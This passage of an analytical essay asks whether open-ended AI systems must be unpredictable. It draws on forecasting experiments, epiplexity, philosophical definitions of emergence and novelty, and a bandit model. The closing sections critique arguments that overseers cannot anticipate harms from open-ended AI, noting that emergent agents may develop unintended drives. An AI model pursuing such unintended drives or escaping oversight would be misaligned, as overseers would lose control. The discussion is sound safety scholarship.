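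The unpublished pairs are the best protection against contamination, but there are so few that flipping a coin would score at least as well about 8% of the time. An observer who always chose the existing method might also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

The main test by Mule and colleagues is more vulnerable to data leakage. They split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the model did not have to predict later research from earlier research. Their pairs from other fields come from papers published in 2024 or later. But Qwen3 and GPT-5 both came out in 2025 and could have been trained on many of those papers too, although if they were, it didn't help them much.

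Forecasting tournaments avoid contamination by asking about events that have not happened yet. They also put the same question to every entrant at the same time, so observers are easy to compare. Mule and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models approached the accuracy of competitive human crowds. But someone still has to write the questions, and a question about a future invention has to describe it at least roughly.

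### Picking a winner and foreseeing an idea

Choosing between two stated outcomes is much easier than forecasting a discovery that nobody has described. Under log loss, an observer who knows nothing can give each of the two outcomes a probability of 50% and lose 1 bit, so even a perfect forecaster can do only 1 bit better. An observer who is right 77% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 77%, loses 0.78 bits on average, which is 0.22 bits better than knowing nothing.

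In the tests above, the observer receives both summaries before it predicts anything. Suppose instead that it had to predict the description of the better idea before anyone had written it. English text contains very roughly one bit per letter, so a summary of 2,000 letters contains about 2,000 bits.

Most of those 2,000 bits concern wording, and a sensible loss would exclude them. But the substance of an idea is also hard to predict. If a million ideas were equally likely to be a laboratory's next success, an observer's loss on the successful one would be about 20 bits.

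Wen and colleagues give fairly good evidence that a trained model can sometimes forecast which of two research ideas works better, even when experts can't. This is a coarse property of a research result. Their system did not have to come up with the ideas, so its success is weak evidence about whether it could have foreseen them.

### Structure that depends on the computing budget

How much structure an observer can extract from data, the quantity that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls epiplexity, depends on the observer's computing power. To define it exactly, fix a limit on running time and consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Each program has a total cost in bits:

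total cost = length of the program + expected log loss on the data

Among the programs that run within the time limit, one has the smallest sum of length and expected log loss. Its length is the *epiplexity* of the data for observers with that time limit, and its expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the information that looks random to them.

The earlier system draws an arch each day with probability 3/4 and otherwise a suspension bridge. A 20-bit program that assigns the two designs equal probability has a loss of 1 bit a day. A 100-bit program that contains the correct odds has a loss of 0.81 bits a day. Over 100 days, the shorter program has the smaller total of program length and loss, at 120 bits against 181. Over 1,000 days, the longer one does, at 911 bits against 1,020. If these are the only programs, the epiplexity rises from 20 bits to 100 as the amount of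 data grows, because the reduction in loss eventually exceeds the 80 extra bits of program length.

Nobody can check every program, so the researchers estimated both quantities by training neural networks. A rough estimate of the epiplexity is the area under the network's loss curve and above its final loss. A loss that keeps falling for a long time means the network is absorbing a lot of structure, while a loss that never falls means there is nothing for that network to learn.

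The first experiment used elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row's state after 48 steps.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
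|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling as computing increases | Medium | High |

A simple program can predict all three without error by applying the rule to 64 cells 48 times, a total of 3,072 updates. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes the output of rule 30 as inherently intractable for observers with limited computation. At this size, however, it was intractable only for a network that had to give the answer without working through the steps. Rule 30 is therefore a clear case in which a weaker observer finds only noise and never learns, while a stronger but still modest observer can predict everything. It also shows that these estimates depend on the type of network as well as the amount of computing.

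### Hidden cells and moving patterns

Another experiment with rule 30 separates the effects of missing information and limited computation. The automaton ran for four steps on a row of 32 cells, and the network had to predict the result from the starting row with the first *h* cells hidden. An observer given the whole starting row can compute the result, so its loss is zero. With enough training, the network's loss fell to *h* bits, the loss due to the hidden cells alone. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with *h*, as expected if the network had to try all 2^*h* possibilities. An observer with less computing power had a loss of more than *h* bits, of which *h* bits came from the missing information and the rest from the lack of computing power.

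A related experiment used random sequences built from eight symbols, in which each symbol determines the odds for the next. The network received some of these odds and had to infer the others from the sequence. During training, it learned first to use the odds it had and later to estimate the missing ones. In the end it did about as well as theory allows. The estimated epiplexity was higher when some of the odds were missing than when all or none were, because the network then needed both skills. The program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything, so a predictor may need skills that the system lacks.

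Another experiment, with rule 54, shows that more computing power can also make an observer's model simpler. The researchers compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked out the rows in between. Direct prediction was better up to a certain computing budget, and its epiplexity rose with the budget. Beyond that point, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the epiplexity fell sharply.

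The researchers explain the result by noting that rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways. An observer without enough computing power to simulate every step can still make useful forecasts by learning how these patterns behave, but it has to learn a long list of facts, whereas an observer with enough power needs only the short rule. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on how the networks' performance changed with their computing budget, and the researchers themselves call it only likely.

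They expect this reversal to be rare, and think that more computing power reveals more structure in most natural data. An experiment with records of chess games fits this view. Some networks were trained on records that listed the moves and then the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. With little computing power, the order made little difference. With more, the records that began with the final position were harder to predict but also had higher epiplexity. Networks trained on them were later better at judging which side had the advantage in a position.

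### Measuring expected loss for two observers

None of these experiments measured how the expected loss changes with both the horizon and the length of the history, which the novelty and learnability conditions require. For example, the 64-cell automaton experiment used only one horizon, 48 steps.

The data on research ideas could help with this. Wen and colleagues used a model whose knowledge ended in June 2024 and reported one score for all the later pairs. Sorting those pairs by date would show whether the model's loss rises as the ideas get further from its training data. Retraining it with later cut-off dates would show whether a longer history lowers the loss on the same pairs. Running both tests on GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo might show that research is open-ended for one but not the other. However, a calibrated observer's expected loss on a choice between two ideas is at most 1 bit,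 so the loss has little room to rise.

AlphaZero would allow a better test, because researchers can repeat its training and save the policy at every stage. A grandmaster could assign probabilities to the moves that later policies will choose, and so could a large network trained on records of many earlier runs. If the grandmaster's loss kept rising with the horizon while the network's stayed flat, the stronger observer would be predicting in detail what the weaker one finds novel. None of the cases above is quite like this. AlphaGo's search and AlphaZero's analysis were part of the systems they predicted, and the models that forecast research predicted only which of two ideas would win.

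## Whether the conflict survives under other definitions of novelty

Hughes and colleagues define novelty as prediction error. If open-ended systems are unpredictable only because of that definition, the conflict should disappear under a definition that doesn't involve prediction, whereas a conflict that is a fact about creative processes should persist under other reasonable definitions. There are many other definitions to try. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, find no agreed way to measure open-endedness, and discuss an approach that treats it as a matter of degree, depending on how many of several features a system has.

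A stronger observer might still be able to forecast a novel product unless the definition of novelty rules out forecasts by everyone, not just by the observer who finds the product novel.

### Unpredictable from the parts

Philosophers had a similar debate about emergence a century ago. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts on their own and in other combinations. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows everything about the atoms in ammonia. Broad thought the archangel could work out the molecule's structure but not its smell, and that this was a fact about ammonia that didn't depend on what anyone knew.

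Under this definition, novelty conflicts with predictability for every observer, even the archangel, but only when predictions start from the parts. Once people have smelled one bottle of ammonia, they can predict the smell of the next, and Broad agreed that a law learned this way is as good for making predictions as any other. A factory that kept producing one emergent compound would therefore be predictable after the first batch.

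In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim replied that claims like Broad's are incomplete. For example, people had called water's transparency and liquidity emergent because nobody could predict them from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. The prediction is trivial if we count forming a transparent liquid when combined with oxygen as a property of hydrogen. If we exclude such properties, whether the prediction is possible depends on which theory of chemistry we may use. A property is therefore emergent only relative to a theory and a list of facts about the parts, and it may stop being emergent when the theory improves. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence reflects the limits of our knowledge at a given time and is not a trait of the thing itself.

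The history of chemistry supports Hempel and Oppenheim's view. In 1927, two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Broad may still be right about smell, which is a harder case because it involves conscious experience. But on Hempel and Oppenheim's account, emergence is relative to a theory, just as novelty is relative to an observer in the definition by Hughes and colleagues. By definition, someone who has only the old theory cannot predict an emergent property from the parts, but chemists would have to find out whether a better theory could predict it.

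### Departures from a model

Peter Cariani, who studied adaptive devices, developed a related idea around 1990 that he called emergence relative to a model. An observer writes down the states a device can be in and the rules by which it moves between them. Emergence occurs when the device departs from this model and the observer has to revise the model to keep predicting the device's behavior.

A computer simulation follows fixed rules, so an observer whose model contains those rules never has to revise it. Nothing in the simulation is emergent for this observer, even if the results are surprising. Cariani contrasted simulations with a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask passed currents through a solution of metal salts, and thin metal threads grew between the electrodes. He gave the device more current when it reacted to sound. The threads eventually formed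 a structure sensitive to sound, although Pask had not fitted a microphone. An observer whose model included only electrical inputs needed a new model.

This definition guarantees the conflict for the observer with the old model, because a departure from the model is a failed prediction. But Pask was trying to get the device to hear, so he got roughly what he hoped for, even though he couldn't have drawn the threads in advance. The definition also separates emergence from unpredictability. The coin-toss counter never departs from a model that gives the right odds, so it is never emergent to an observer with that model, however hard its distant positions are to predict.

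### Surprise as a test

In *Design, Observation, Surprise!* (1999), Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère propose a test for emergence in artificial life that requires an observer to be surprised. A designer describes the local interactions between a system's components in one language. An observer who knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in another. The behaviour is emergent if the observer finds the causal link between the two descriptions non-obvious and is therefore surprised.

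The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, is a good candidate. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. The rules mention neither gliders nor movement, so people who see a glider for the first time are often surprised. But its path is easy to predict: after 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, if nothing gets in its way. People can be surprised that such simple rules produce a moving object and still know exactly where it will go. So despite its name, the test does not rule out prediction.

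Critics object that surprise depends on the observer and wears off. Anybody can follow a glider in the Game of Life through its four steps on squared paper. After that, the link between the rules and the glider's movement is fairly obvious, so the glider stops being emergent, although it hasn't changed. In 1997, Mark Bedau had already proposed a definition that avoids this problem. He called a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules but can be derived only by simulation. The R-pentomino, another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and nobody knows how to get that number without running the pattern or something equivalent. This definition rules out shortcuts, but an observer with a faster computer can still predict the outcome by running the pattern first.

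Ronald and Sipper returned to the subject in 2000 because engineers usually want to avoid surprises. They distinguished "surprising surprise", which takes people completely aback, from "unsurprising surprise", which stays within known limits. A circuit designed by simulated evolution could be an unsurprising surprise if its builders don't understand how it works but can rely on it to do its job.

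### New to a person, new in history

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody in history has had. Calculus was new to Leibniz when he invented it, but Newton had invented it earlier.

Something can be new to one person even if someone else predicted it in detail. A teacher who asks her pupils to tear the corners off paper triangles and fit them together can be nearly certain that one pupil will notice that the corners make a straight line. The discovery is new to the pupil, although the teacher planned the lesson around it.

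Historical novelty is different because, as with the wheel, nobody can describe an idea in full without having it. If a forecaster writes down on Monday the proof that a mathematician will find on Friday, the forecaster had it first and Friday's proof is no longer historically new. A detailed forecast of an idea therefore conflicts with the idea's historical novelty whenever the forecaster's ideas count as part of history. The forecast changes who gets credit for the proof, but it need not change anything else, and the mathematician's week could still go exactly as predicted.

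Boden also required creative ideas to be surprising, and she distinguished several kinds of surprise. The deepest comes from ideas that no one could have had without changing the rules of their subject. Novelty of this kind conflicts with predictability for people who think only within the old rules but, as with Cariani's definition, not necessarily for someone who already has the new ones.

### Progress in compression

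Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has proposed that data are interesting to a learner if they allow it to improve its compression of what it has observed:

compression progress = length of the record before learning − length after learning

Suppose a learner records 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. While the learner thinks the coin is fair, the record takes 1,000 bits. Once it learns the true odds, the record takes about 469 bits on average, plus a few bits to store the odds, so the progress is about 531 bits. A fair coin would give no progress, and neither would a biased coin whose odds the learner already knew. The remaining 469 bits are due to chance and don't make the coin any more interesting.

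Part of the conflict is unavoidable under this definition, because a learner that already predicts as well as possible can't make progress. But the learner's loss doesn't have to rise with the horizon, and a second observer who knows both the coin and the learner can calculate beforehand that the learner will save about 531 bits. Schmidhuber's artificial agents try to predict where they will make the most progress so that they can look there next, which works only if their progress is at least partly predictable.

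### A machine that counts

*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) sorts earlier definitions of open-endedness into four groups. Some require a perpetual production of novelty, others unbounded evolution, others a continual production of complexity, and a few treat open-endedness as the essence of life. None of the four is defined in terms of prediction, so we can ask whether a very predictable machine, such as one that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, meets any of them.

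The definition by Sigaud and colleagues only requires that an observer regard each number the machine produces as new. An observer who knows the rule can do so and still have no prediction loss at any horizon. Under this definition, the machine is therefore both predictable and open-ended for that observer.

Sigaud and colleagues call the counting example simplistic. They mention another easy case, a robot whose goal is to travel ever closer to its top speed without reaching it. If it aims for 50% of its top speed, then 75%, then 87.5% and so on, every goal differs from all earlier ones. But an observer who treats two speeds as the same when they differ by less than 1% of the top speed will find nothing new after the sixth goal.

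Sigaud and colleagues suggest two ways to exclude such cases. One is to choose a more demanding observer, who accepts a product only if it is "substantially new" or "interestingly new". If this observer finds things interesting only when they are surprising, the conflict returns, because novelty again depends on what the observer can predict. The other way is to require new kinds of goal as well as new goals. This doesn't bring the conflict back, because a machine could work through single numbers in its first year, pairs in its second and triples in its third, and still be completely predictable. They accept that even a process that keeps producing new kinds of goal can be trivial.

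Defining novelty by complexity gives a similar result. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) defines a system as open-ended with respect to a measure of complexity if each state is eventually followed by a more complex one. Suppose the measure is Kolmogorov complexity. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of up to *n* bits, so a machine that never repeats a number must eventually print one that needs a longer program. The counting machine therefore meets this definition too, though the highest complexity it has reached grows slowly. The first million numbers all have complexities of at most about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead.

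The same paper also considers stricter measures, which give random objects a low score. It argues that steady growth on these measures requires undecidability, meaning that no program can answer every question of a certain kind about the system's future. This form of the conflict is more interesting because it would follow from a theorem about complexity instead of from a choice to define novelty as prediction error. It is also limited, because the systems are computable and an observer with enough time can run one ahead to any given step. The observer only lacks a general method for finding the steps at which the complex states appear.

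### Novelty that changes the model

Banzhaf and colleagues keep continual novelty but define novelty relative to a model of the system and a meta-model. The meta-model sets out the kinds of things that models may contain, such as entities and levels. Variation is novelty that the current model can describe, innovation requires a change in the model, and emergence requires a change in the meta-model.

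In a model of a city's traffic that contains cars and bicycles, a day with a record number of cars is a variation. If the city introduces trams, the model needs a new kind of vehicle, which is an innovation. Cars might then start to travel in convoys that steer and brake as one. If the meta-model allowed only for individual vehicles, it now needs a second level at which a group of vehicles is itself an entity, which is emergence.

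An observer can't forecast the trams in detail with a model that has no place for them, so innovation and emergence conflict with predictability by definition. But the conflict applies only to that model. The transport planner who ordered the trams has known for years when they would arrive. Banzhaf and colleagues make the same point about a new species, whose appearance would not take us outside our model if we were already using one that described the system as it will be afterwards. Even an observer with the old model may notice that the city has introduced a new kind of vehicle about every thirty years, and expect another.

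Unpredictability isn't enough for innovation, because variations can be arbitrarily unpredictable. For example, every position of the coin-toss counter is a variation, even at horizons where an observer has little idea where it will be.

Open-endedness can have rules, though Banzhaf and colleagues wonder whether the idea is contradictory, since rules exclude some possibilities that would otherwise be open. Rules can exclude a great deal and still leave infinitely many possibilities. The counting machine, for example, will never run out of numbers to print, even though it can never print a fraction.

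They also distinguish engineering models, which specify what a system is meant to do, from scientific models, which describe what it is observed to do. When a system doesn't match its model, an engineer fixes the system, such as a collapsed bridge, while a scientist fixes the model. A programmer can have a complete engineering model of a simulated world but a poor scientific model of what happens in it, and then has to revise the scientific model repeatedly. This is so even though a second copy of the program, started from the same state with the same random numbers, would show everything in advance.

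In *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry*, Stepney and Hickinbotham (2020) applied these definitions to Stringmol and found variation, innovation and emergence. Stringmol is an artificial chemistry whose molecules are short programs that act on one another. Some molecules copy others, and parasites exploit the copiers. Because the programs can modify themselves, the system uses some of the novelties, while others are visible only to outside observers. The novelties the system uses would affect what happens next even if nobody were watching.

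Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, argue that living things use models of themselves and their surroundings to anticipate the future. These models are never entirely correct, so they sometimes lead to errors, and some of those errors are a source of novelty. On this view a failed prediction is one of the causes of novelty, not part of its definition, and biologists could test the claim by looking for new behaviour that began as a mistake. An outside observer could still predict the mistakes, as a birdwatcher may know that a robin is about to attack its own reflection in a window.

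### The information that a reward requires

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, by Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy, replaces novelty with the information an agent needs in order to keep earning more. Its central concept is the *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward, which is the smallest amount of information about the environment that is enough, on average, to choose actions with that expected reward. In symbols, if θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and *A* for the agent's action:

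bit-equivalent of ρ = the smallest possible *I*(θ; *A*), given that the expected reward is at least ρ

*I*(θ; *A*), the mutual information between the facts and the action, measures how much the action reveals about the facts. It is zero if the agent chooses independently of the facts.

Suppose one of four equally likely boxes contains a prize worth 1. An agent that picks blindly has an expected reward of 1/4, so the bit-equivalent of 1/4 is zero. An expected reward of 1 requires the agent to know which box holds the prize, which takes 2 bits. An expected reward of 1/2 takes only about 0.21 bits, because an unreliable hint is enough. No reward in this game has a bit-equivalent above 2 bits, however long the agent plays.

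An environment is open-ended only if some agent's average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time, and having infinitely many choices doesn't guarantee that. If there are infinitely many boxes with independent contents, an agent that has played *T* times has tried at most *T* of them. Naming the best of those takes at most log₂ *T* bits, which is about 10 bits after 1,000 tries and 20 after a million. This growth is far slower than proportional to time.

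### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy prove that an environment called the *insatiable linear bandit* is open-ended. It is like an endless row of switches, which they call coordinates. Each switch has a fixed hidden value, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At every step, the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus random noise. An agent that turns on switches blindly loses 1 per switch on average. An agent that knows a switch's value turns it on only if the value is positive, which is true of about 15.9% of switches.

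Information limits the agent's expected reward. Suppose the agent turns on *n* switches on average and its choice carries *I* nats of information about the switches' values. If it chose blindly, its expected reward would be −*n*, and Zhu and Van Roy show that information can add at most √(2*In*). The expected reward is therefore at most √(2*In*) − *n*. This bound peaks at *I*/2, when *n* = *I*/2, so each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits.

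The paper does not work out what this means for someone forecasting the agent, so the table calculates it from the paper's formulas. The forecaster knows how the environment works but none of the hidden values. The agent knows the values of the first 100, 1,000 or 10,000 switches and chooses the best set of them. The reward excludes random noise, and the margin covers roughly 95% of cases.

| Switches the agent knows | Expected reward | Margin | Expected number switched on | Forecaster's log loss on which are on |
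|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 | ±5 | 16 | 63 bits |
| 1,000 | 83 | ±16 | 159 | 631 bits |
| 10,000 | 833 | ±51 | 1,587 | 6,311 bits |

Each known switch adds about 0.083 to the expected reward, so 1,000 of them add about 83. The forecaster can predict this total before anyone measures a value. The forecaster can also predict that about 159 switches will be on, but not which ones, and the loss on the full pattern is 631 bits. An expected reward of 83 requires at least 240 bits of information about the environment, and an agent that knows all 1,000 values earns it with a choice that carries 631 bits.

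As the agent learns about more switches, its choices become harder to predict, but its reward becomes easier to predict relative to the reward's size. The margin of error falls from about 62% of the expected reward to 19% and then 6%, though it grows in absolute terms. Later rewards are therefore harder to predict by squared error but easier by percentage error. Zhu and Van Roy's definition doesn't involve a forecaster, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two measures.

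It does require another kind of ignorance, about the hidden values. Someone who knew them all at the outset would need no further information to earn any reward, so the bit-equivalent would always be zero and the environment would not be open-ended for them. They could also predict every choice of an agent that knew the first 1,000 values.

The agent has to learn the values from its rewards, and common methods fail at this. Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws values at random from its beliefs and acts as if they were true, would turn on 15.9% of the switches it had never tried. With 1,000 untried switches, the average loss would be about 159, and with infinitely many switches the method doesn't produce a permissible action. An agent that considers only the first *M* switches avoids these losses, but the bit-equivalent of its rewards never exceeds *M* bits.

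Zhu and Van Roy's solution is an agent that considers more switches as time passes. It works in stages of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and the number of switches it considers roughly doubles from one stage to the next. They prove that its total expected reward grows at least in proportion to the square of time. An observer can use this proof to forecast how an open-ended learner will perform, and anyone who knows the schedule also knows how many switches the agent will be considering at any future step. The result covers only bandits, where actions don't change the environment, and Zhu and Van Roy leave more realistic settings to later work. But one such environment is enough to show that, on their definition, an observer can make accurate long-range forecasts of a coarse property as important as reward even when the agent is open-ended.

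### Can any fixed measure capture open-endedness?

Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, argue that attempts to quantify open-endedness miss the point, because an open-ended system will eventually move outside the current model of its behaviour, and therefore outside any measure based on that model. They apply several measures to eight long runs of a version of Stringmol with molecules spread out in space. They conclude that researchers should try to understand the mechanisms that make a system open-ended, not just measure its open-endedness.

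*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* agrees and describes a weakness of this sort in Bedau's activity statistics. They track how long each component of a system persists, so they can miss an existing component acquiring a new function. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal used them to fly, and a record of which animals had feathers would not show that change.

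Hughes and colleagues disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham, replying that once we choose an observer, we can measure whether a system is open-ended for that observer, and prove theorems and run experiments about it. If we care about human observers, we can test how well people predict the system. Hughes and colleagues also suggest using language models to judge novelty and learnability, or training an algorithm that updates its predictions after each artifact.

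This reply shows that one can measure something, but not that the measurement captures everything new. The observer's model may change as it learns, but Hughes and colleagues require the loss to stay fixed. Suppose an observer of Stringmol measures loss only on the molecules' lengths. If parasites find a new way to exploit the copiers without changing any lengths, the loss won't reflect it. A loss that covers more features would help, but it would still miss anything new in the features it left out.

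Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument also has a gap. It applies to measures that depend on the current model, but not to a count of how often researchers have to revise their models. That count can keep rising as long as the system produces innovations, so no single innovation makes it out of date. Since Stringmol runs on a computer, one could also describe its whole state bit by bit, and nothing it does could fall outside that description. The description would be complete but hard to interpret, like an account of a chess game that gives the position of every atom in the pieces. It is difficult to decide in advance which differences matter, and people may reasonably change their minds as they watch.

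Their advice to study mechanisms is sound either way, and it helps with forecasting. For example, someone who knows that a Stringmol molecule can act only on molecules it touches can put an upper bound on how fast a new parasite will spread, without knowing what the parasite will be like.

### How to test the conflict

Three of these definitions leave entirely open whether the conflict survives: a supply of products that are new to the observer, growth in simple measures of complexity, and rewards that require ever more information. The definitions of Cariani, Schmidhuber, and Banzhaf and colleagues rule out some forecasts by one observer or from one model, but whether another observer can do better is an empirical question. Only Broad's emergence and Boden's historical novelty rule out a type of forecast for everyone, and people can still predict a good deal under both.

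To find out whether creative systems are harder to predict, researchers would have to score novelty without using the forecaster's errors. Otherwise they would find the conflict whether or not it exists. For example, they could run Stringmol 200 times with different random numbers and ask judges who haven't seen any forecasts to mark each point at which they had to revise their model of what was happening. A learning algorithm could train on 150 of the runs and then, at regular intervals in the other 50, forecast when the next innovation would come and what it would be like.

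If novelty and predictability really conflict, forecasts should be worse for the runs with more innovations, and giving the forecaster a larger computer or more training runs should not remove the difference. If the difference shrinks as the forecaster improves, novelty is hard to predict mainly for weak observers. The researchers would also have to compare runs with similar rates of random mutation, because mutation could make a run both more innovative and harder to predict. They should score forecasts of how many innovations the next million steps will bring separately from forecasts of what those innovations will be, since the insatiable bandit shows that one can become easier as the other becomes harder.

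## The safety argument that draws unpredictability from the definition

The worry that open-ended AI is hard to control is older than the definition by Hughes and colleagues. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether people can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe, and left the question open. Neither of their two reasons for doubt depends on the definition of novelty.

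One reason is that such searches are complex systems. Their products compete, cooperate and alter one another's surroundings, so a small change at the start can have large effects much later. The other is that the designer has only indirect influence, which Ecoffet and colleagues compare to a regulator's influence over an economy. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes that a simulated world will produce intelligence can only set up conditions that might lead there, such as a struggle to survive. The agents that emerge may have drives of their own. Biological evolution favoured reproduction, but people evolved a sexual desire that they can satisfy while using birth control.

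They also thought that open-ended searches might have large-scale regularities that people could predict and exploit, and they found evidence on both sides. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders needed only 30 generations to produce tame foxes. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem that prompted their release. One difference is that breeders can look at each generation before choosing the parents of the next, while nobody could recover the toads after their release.

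### How an open question became a property

Four years later, Hughes and colleagues described open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". The phrase comes from a passage on why they think such systems are harder to steer than a single agent trained on rewards, partly because there is often no well-defined objective to change. "By design" is weaker than "by definition", because engineers who set out to build a surprising system may fail or change their minds. But Hughes and colleagues also write that the artifacts will "by definition appear novel" and, citing the physicist David Deutsch, call the creation of knowledge inherently unpredictable. They therefore base unpredictability on the aims of engineers, the meaning of a word and a general claim about knowledge, without separating the three.

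Sheth and colleagues rely most on the meaning of "open-ended". An early version of their paper calls open-ended AI "necessarily unpredictable" because it tends to generate novel artifacts, and the later version makes unpredictability part of its structure. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's summary for the public, leaves out the observer. It says that as systems become more creative and autonomous, their behaviour becomes harder to predict, evaluate and control.

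Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous new virus. The people who start the system can't tell which discoveries it will make later, so they can't tell whether those discoveries will be safe. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An open-ended system meets the novelty condition for some observer.
2. This observer therefore predicts later artifacts worse and worse.
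3. An observer who can't predict the artifacts can't anticipate the harmful ones.
4. The observer is whoever must keep the system safe, so that person or group can't do the job properly.

The first step is true by definition of any system that is open-ended for the observer, but someone has to determine which systems are. Sheth and colleagues discuss several systems intended to be open-ended, including POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them. Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for people, but expect its novelty to level off once the agents can cross every terrain it can generate. An argument that starts from the novelty condition would then stop applying to POET, even if the agents were still dangerous.

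### From higher loss to lower probability

The novelty condition applies to an observer who has stopped learning, but overseers normally keep watching. Even for an observer who has stopped learning, the second step needs care because Sheth and colleagues reach it by translating losses into probabilities.

As explained earlier, this translation fails for averages, because the expected log loss and the average probability can rise together, as they do here:

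| Day | Probability given to the artifact that appears | Expected log loss | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Always 0.3 | 1.74 bits | 0.3 |
| Tuesday | 0.9 or 0.01, with equal chance | 3.40 bits | 0.455 |

This happens because the loss is logarithmic. A fall in probability from 0.3 to 0.01 adds 4.9 bits to the loss, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 removes only 1.6 bits.

A different kind of average repairs the step. The *geometric mean* of two numbers is the square root of their product, and under log loss it is tied exactly to the expected loss:

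geometric mean of the probabilities = 2^(−expected log loss)

On Monday the geometric mean is 0.3, and on Tuesday it is √(0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.095. The novelty condition implies that there is always a later artifact with a lower geometric mean. But a few probabilities close to zero can greatly lower a geometric mean even if the observer is nearly always right, as with the program that draws a standard arch on 99% of days and something unheard-of on the others.

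Sheth and colleagues could reply that safety depends on the worst cases, so the average should be sensitive to them. An overseer would have good reason to prefer Monday, because on Tuesday the artifact is an almost complete surprise half the time. That defence is fair, but it supports only the more modest conclusion that the observer may later face some severe surprises. Nothing so far implies that these will be harmful.

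### From unpredictable artifacts to unforeseen harm

In their formal account of risk, Sheth and colleagues use a separate function for the harm an artifact does. The novelty condition doesn't include this function, so the third step needs another premise to connect novelty to harm.

Suppose a program picks one design at random from a list, and a calibrated observer knows how many of the designs are harmful.

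| Designs on the list | Harmful designs | Expected log loss on the design | Expected log loss on whether it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.0 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10.0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 19.9 bits | 0 bits |

If the list of possible designs grows from a thousand to a million, the design becomes much harder to predict. Whether it is harmful may become easier to predict, harder, or neither, depending on the added designs. A calibrated observer's loss on this yes-or-no question is at most 1 bit, even if the loss on the designs grows without limit.

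An observer who can predict the artifacts in full can also predict the harm, provided they can recognise it. The probability that an observer gives to "some harmful design" is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful designs, so it is at least as large as the probability of any one of them. The same is true of "some harmless design". The log loss on the question of harm is therefore never larger than the loss on the design itself. Sheth and colleagues need the converse, that an observer who can't predict the artifacts can't predict the harm, and the table shows that this is false in general.

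They accept a similar point about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. They write that failures of alignment are "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone" and attribute them to other features of open-ended systems: the designers supply only implicit incentives, the system's goals may change as it develops, and well-behaved components may interact badly. The same caution would be appropriate for the claim about anticipating harm.

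Their test for acceptable risk has a further weakness, because it uses the observer's own estimate of harm. If the threshold is 5 and an overseer estimates 2 for an artifact whose true harm is 80, the artifact passes. A complacent overseer could approve everything. Sheth and colleagues could answer that estimates are all anyone has, because nobody knows the true harm beforehand. That is true, but people can check how accurate an overseer's past estimates were before they rely on new ones.

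The word "safety" also makes the step look easier than it is. Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks systematically, because nobody can list in advance the errors of a system that keeps producing new things. By this definition, a system that never harms anyone is still unsafe if nobody can assess its risks, so unpredictability counts against safety almost automatically. Readers who take "unsafe" to mean "likely to cause harm" will conclude more than the argument supports.

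### Does a fixed objective make a system predictable?

Sheth and colleagues' second argument for unpredictability doesn't use the novelty condition. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent to maximise a reward, so anyone who knows the reward can expect the agent to do things that earn a lot of it. They argue that open-ended AI has no such objective to help with forecasts.

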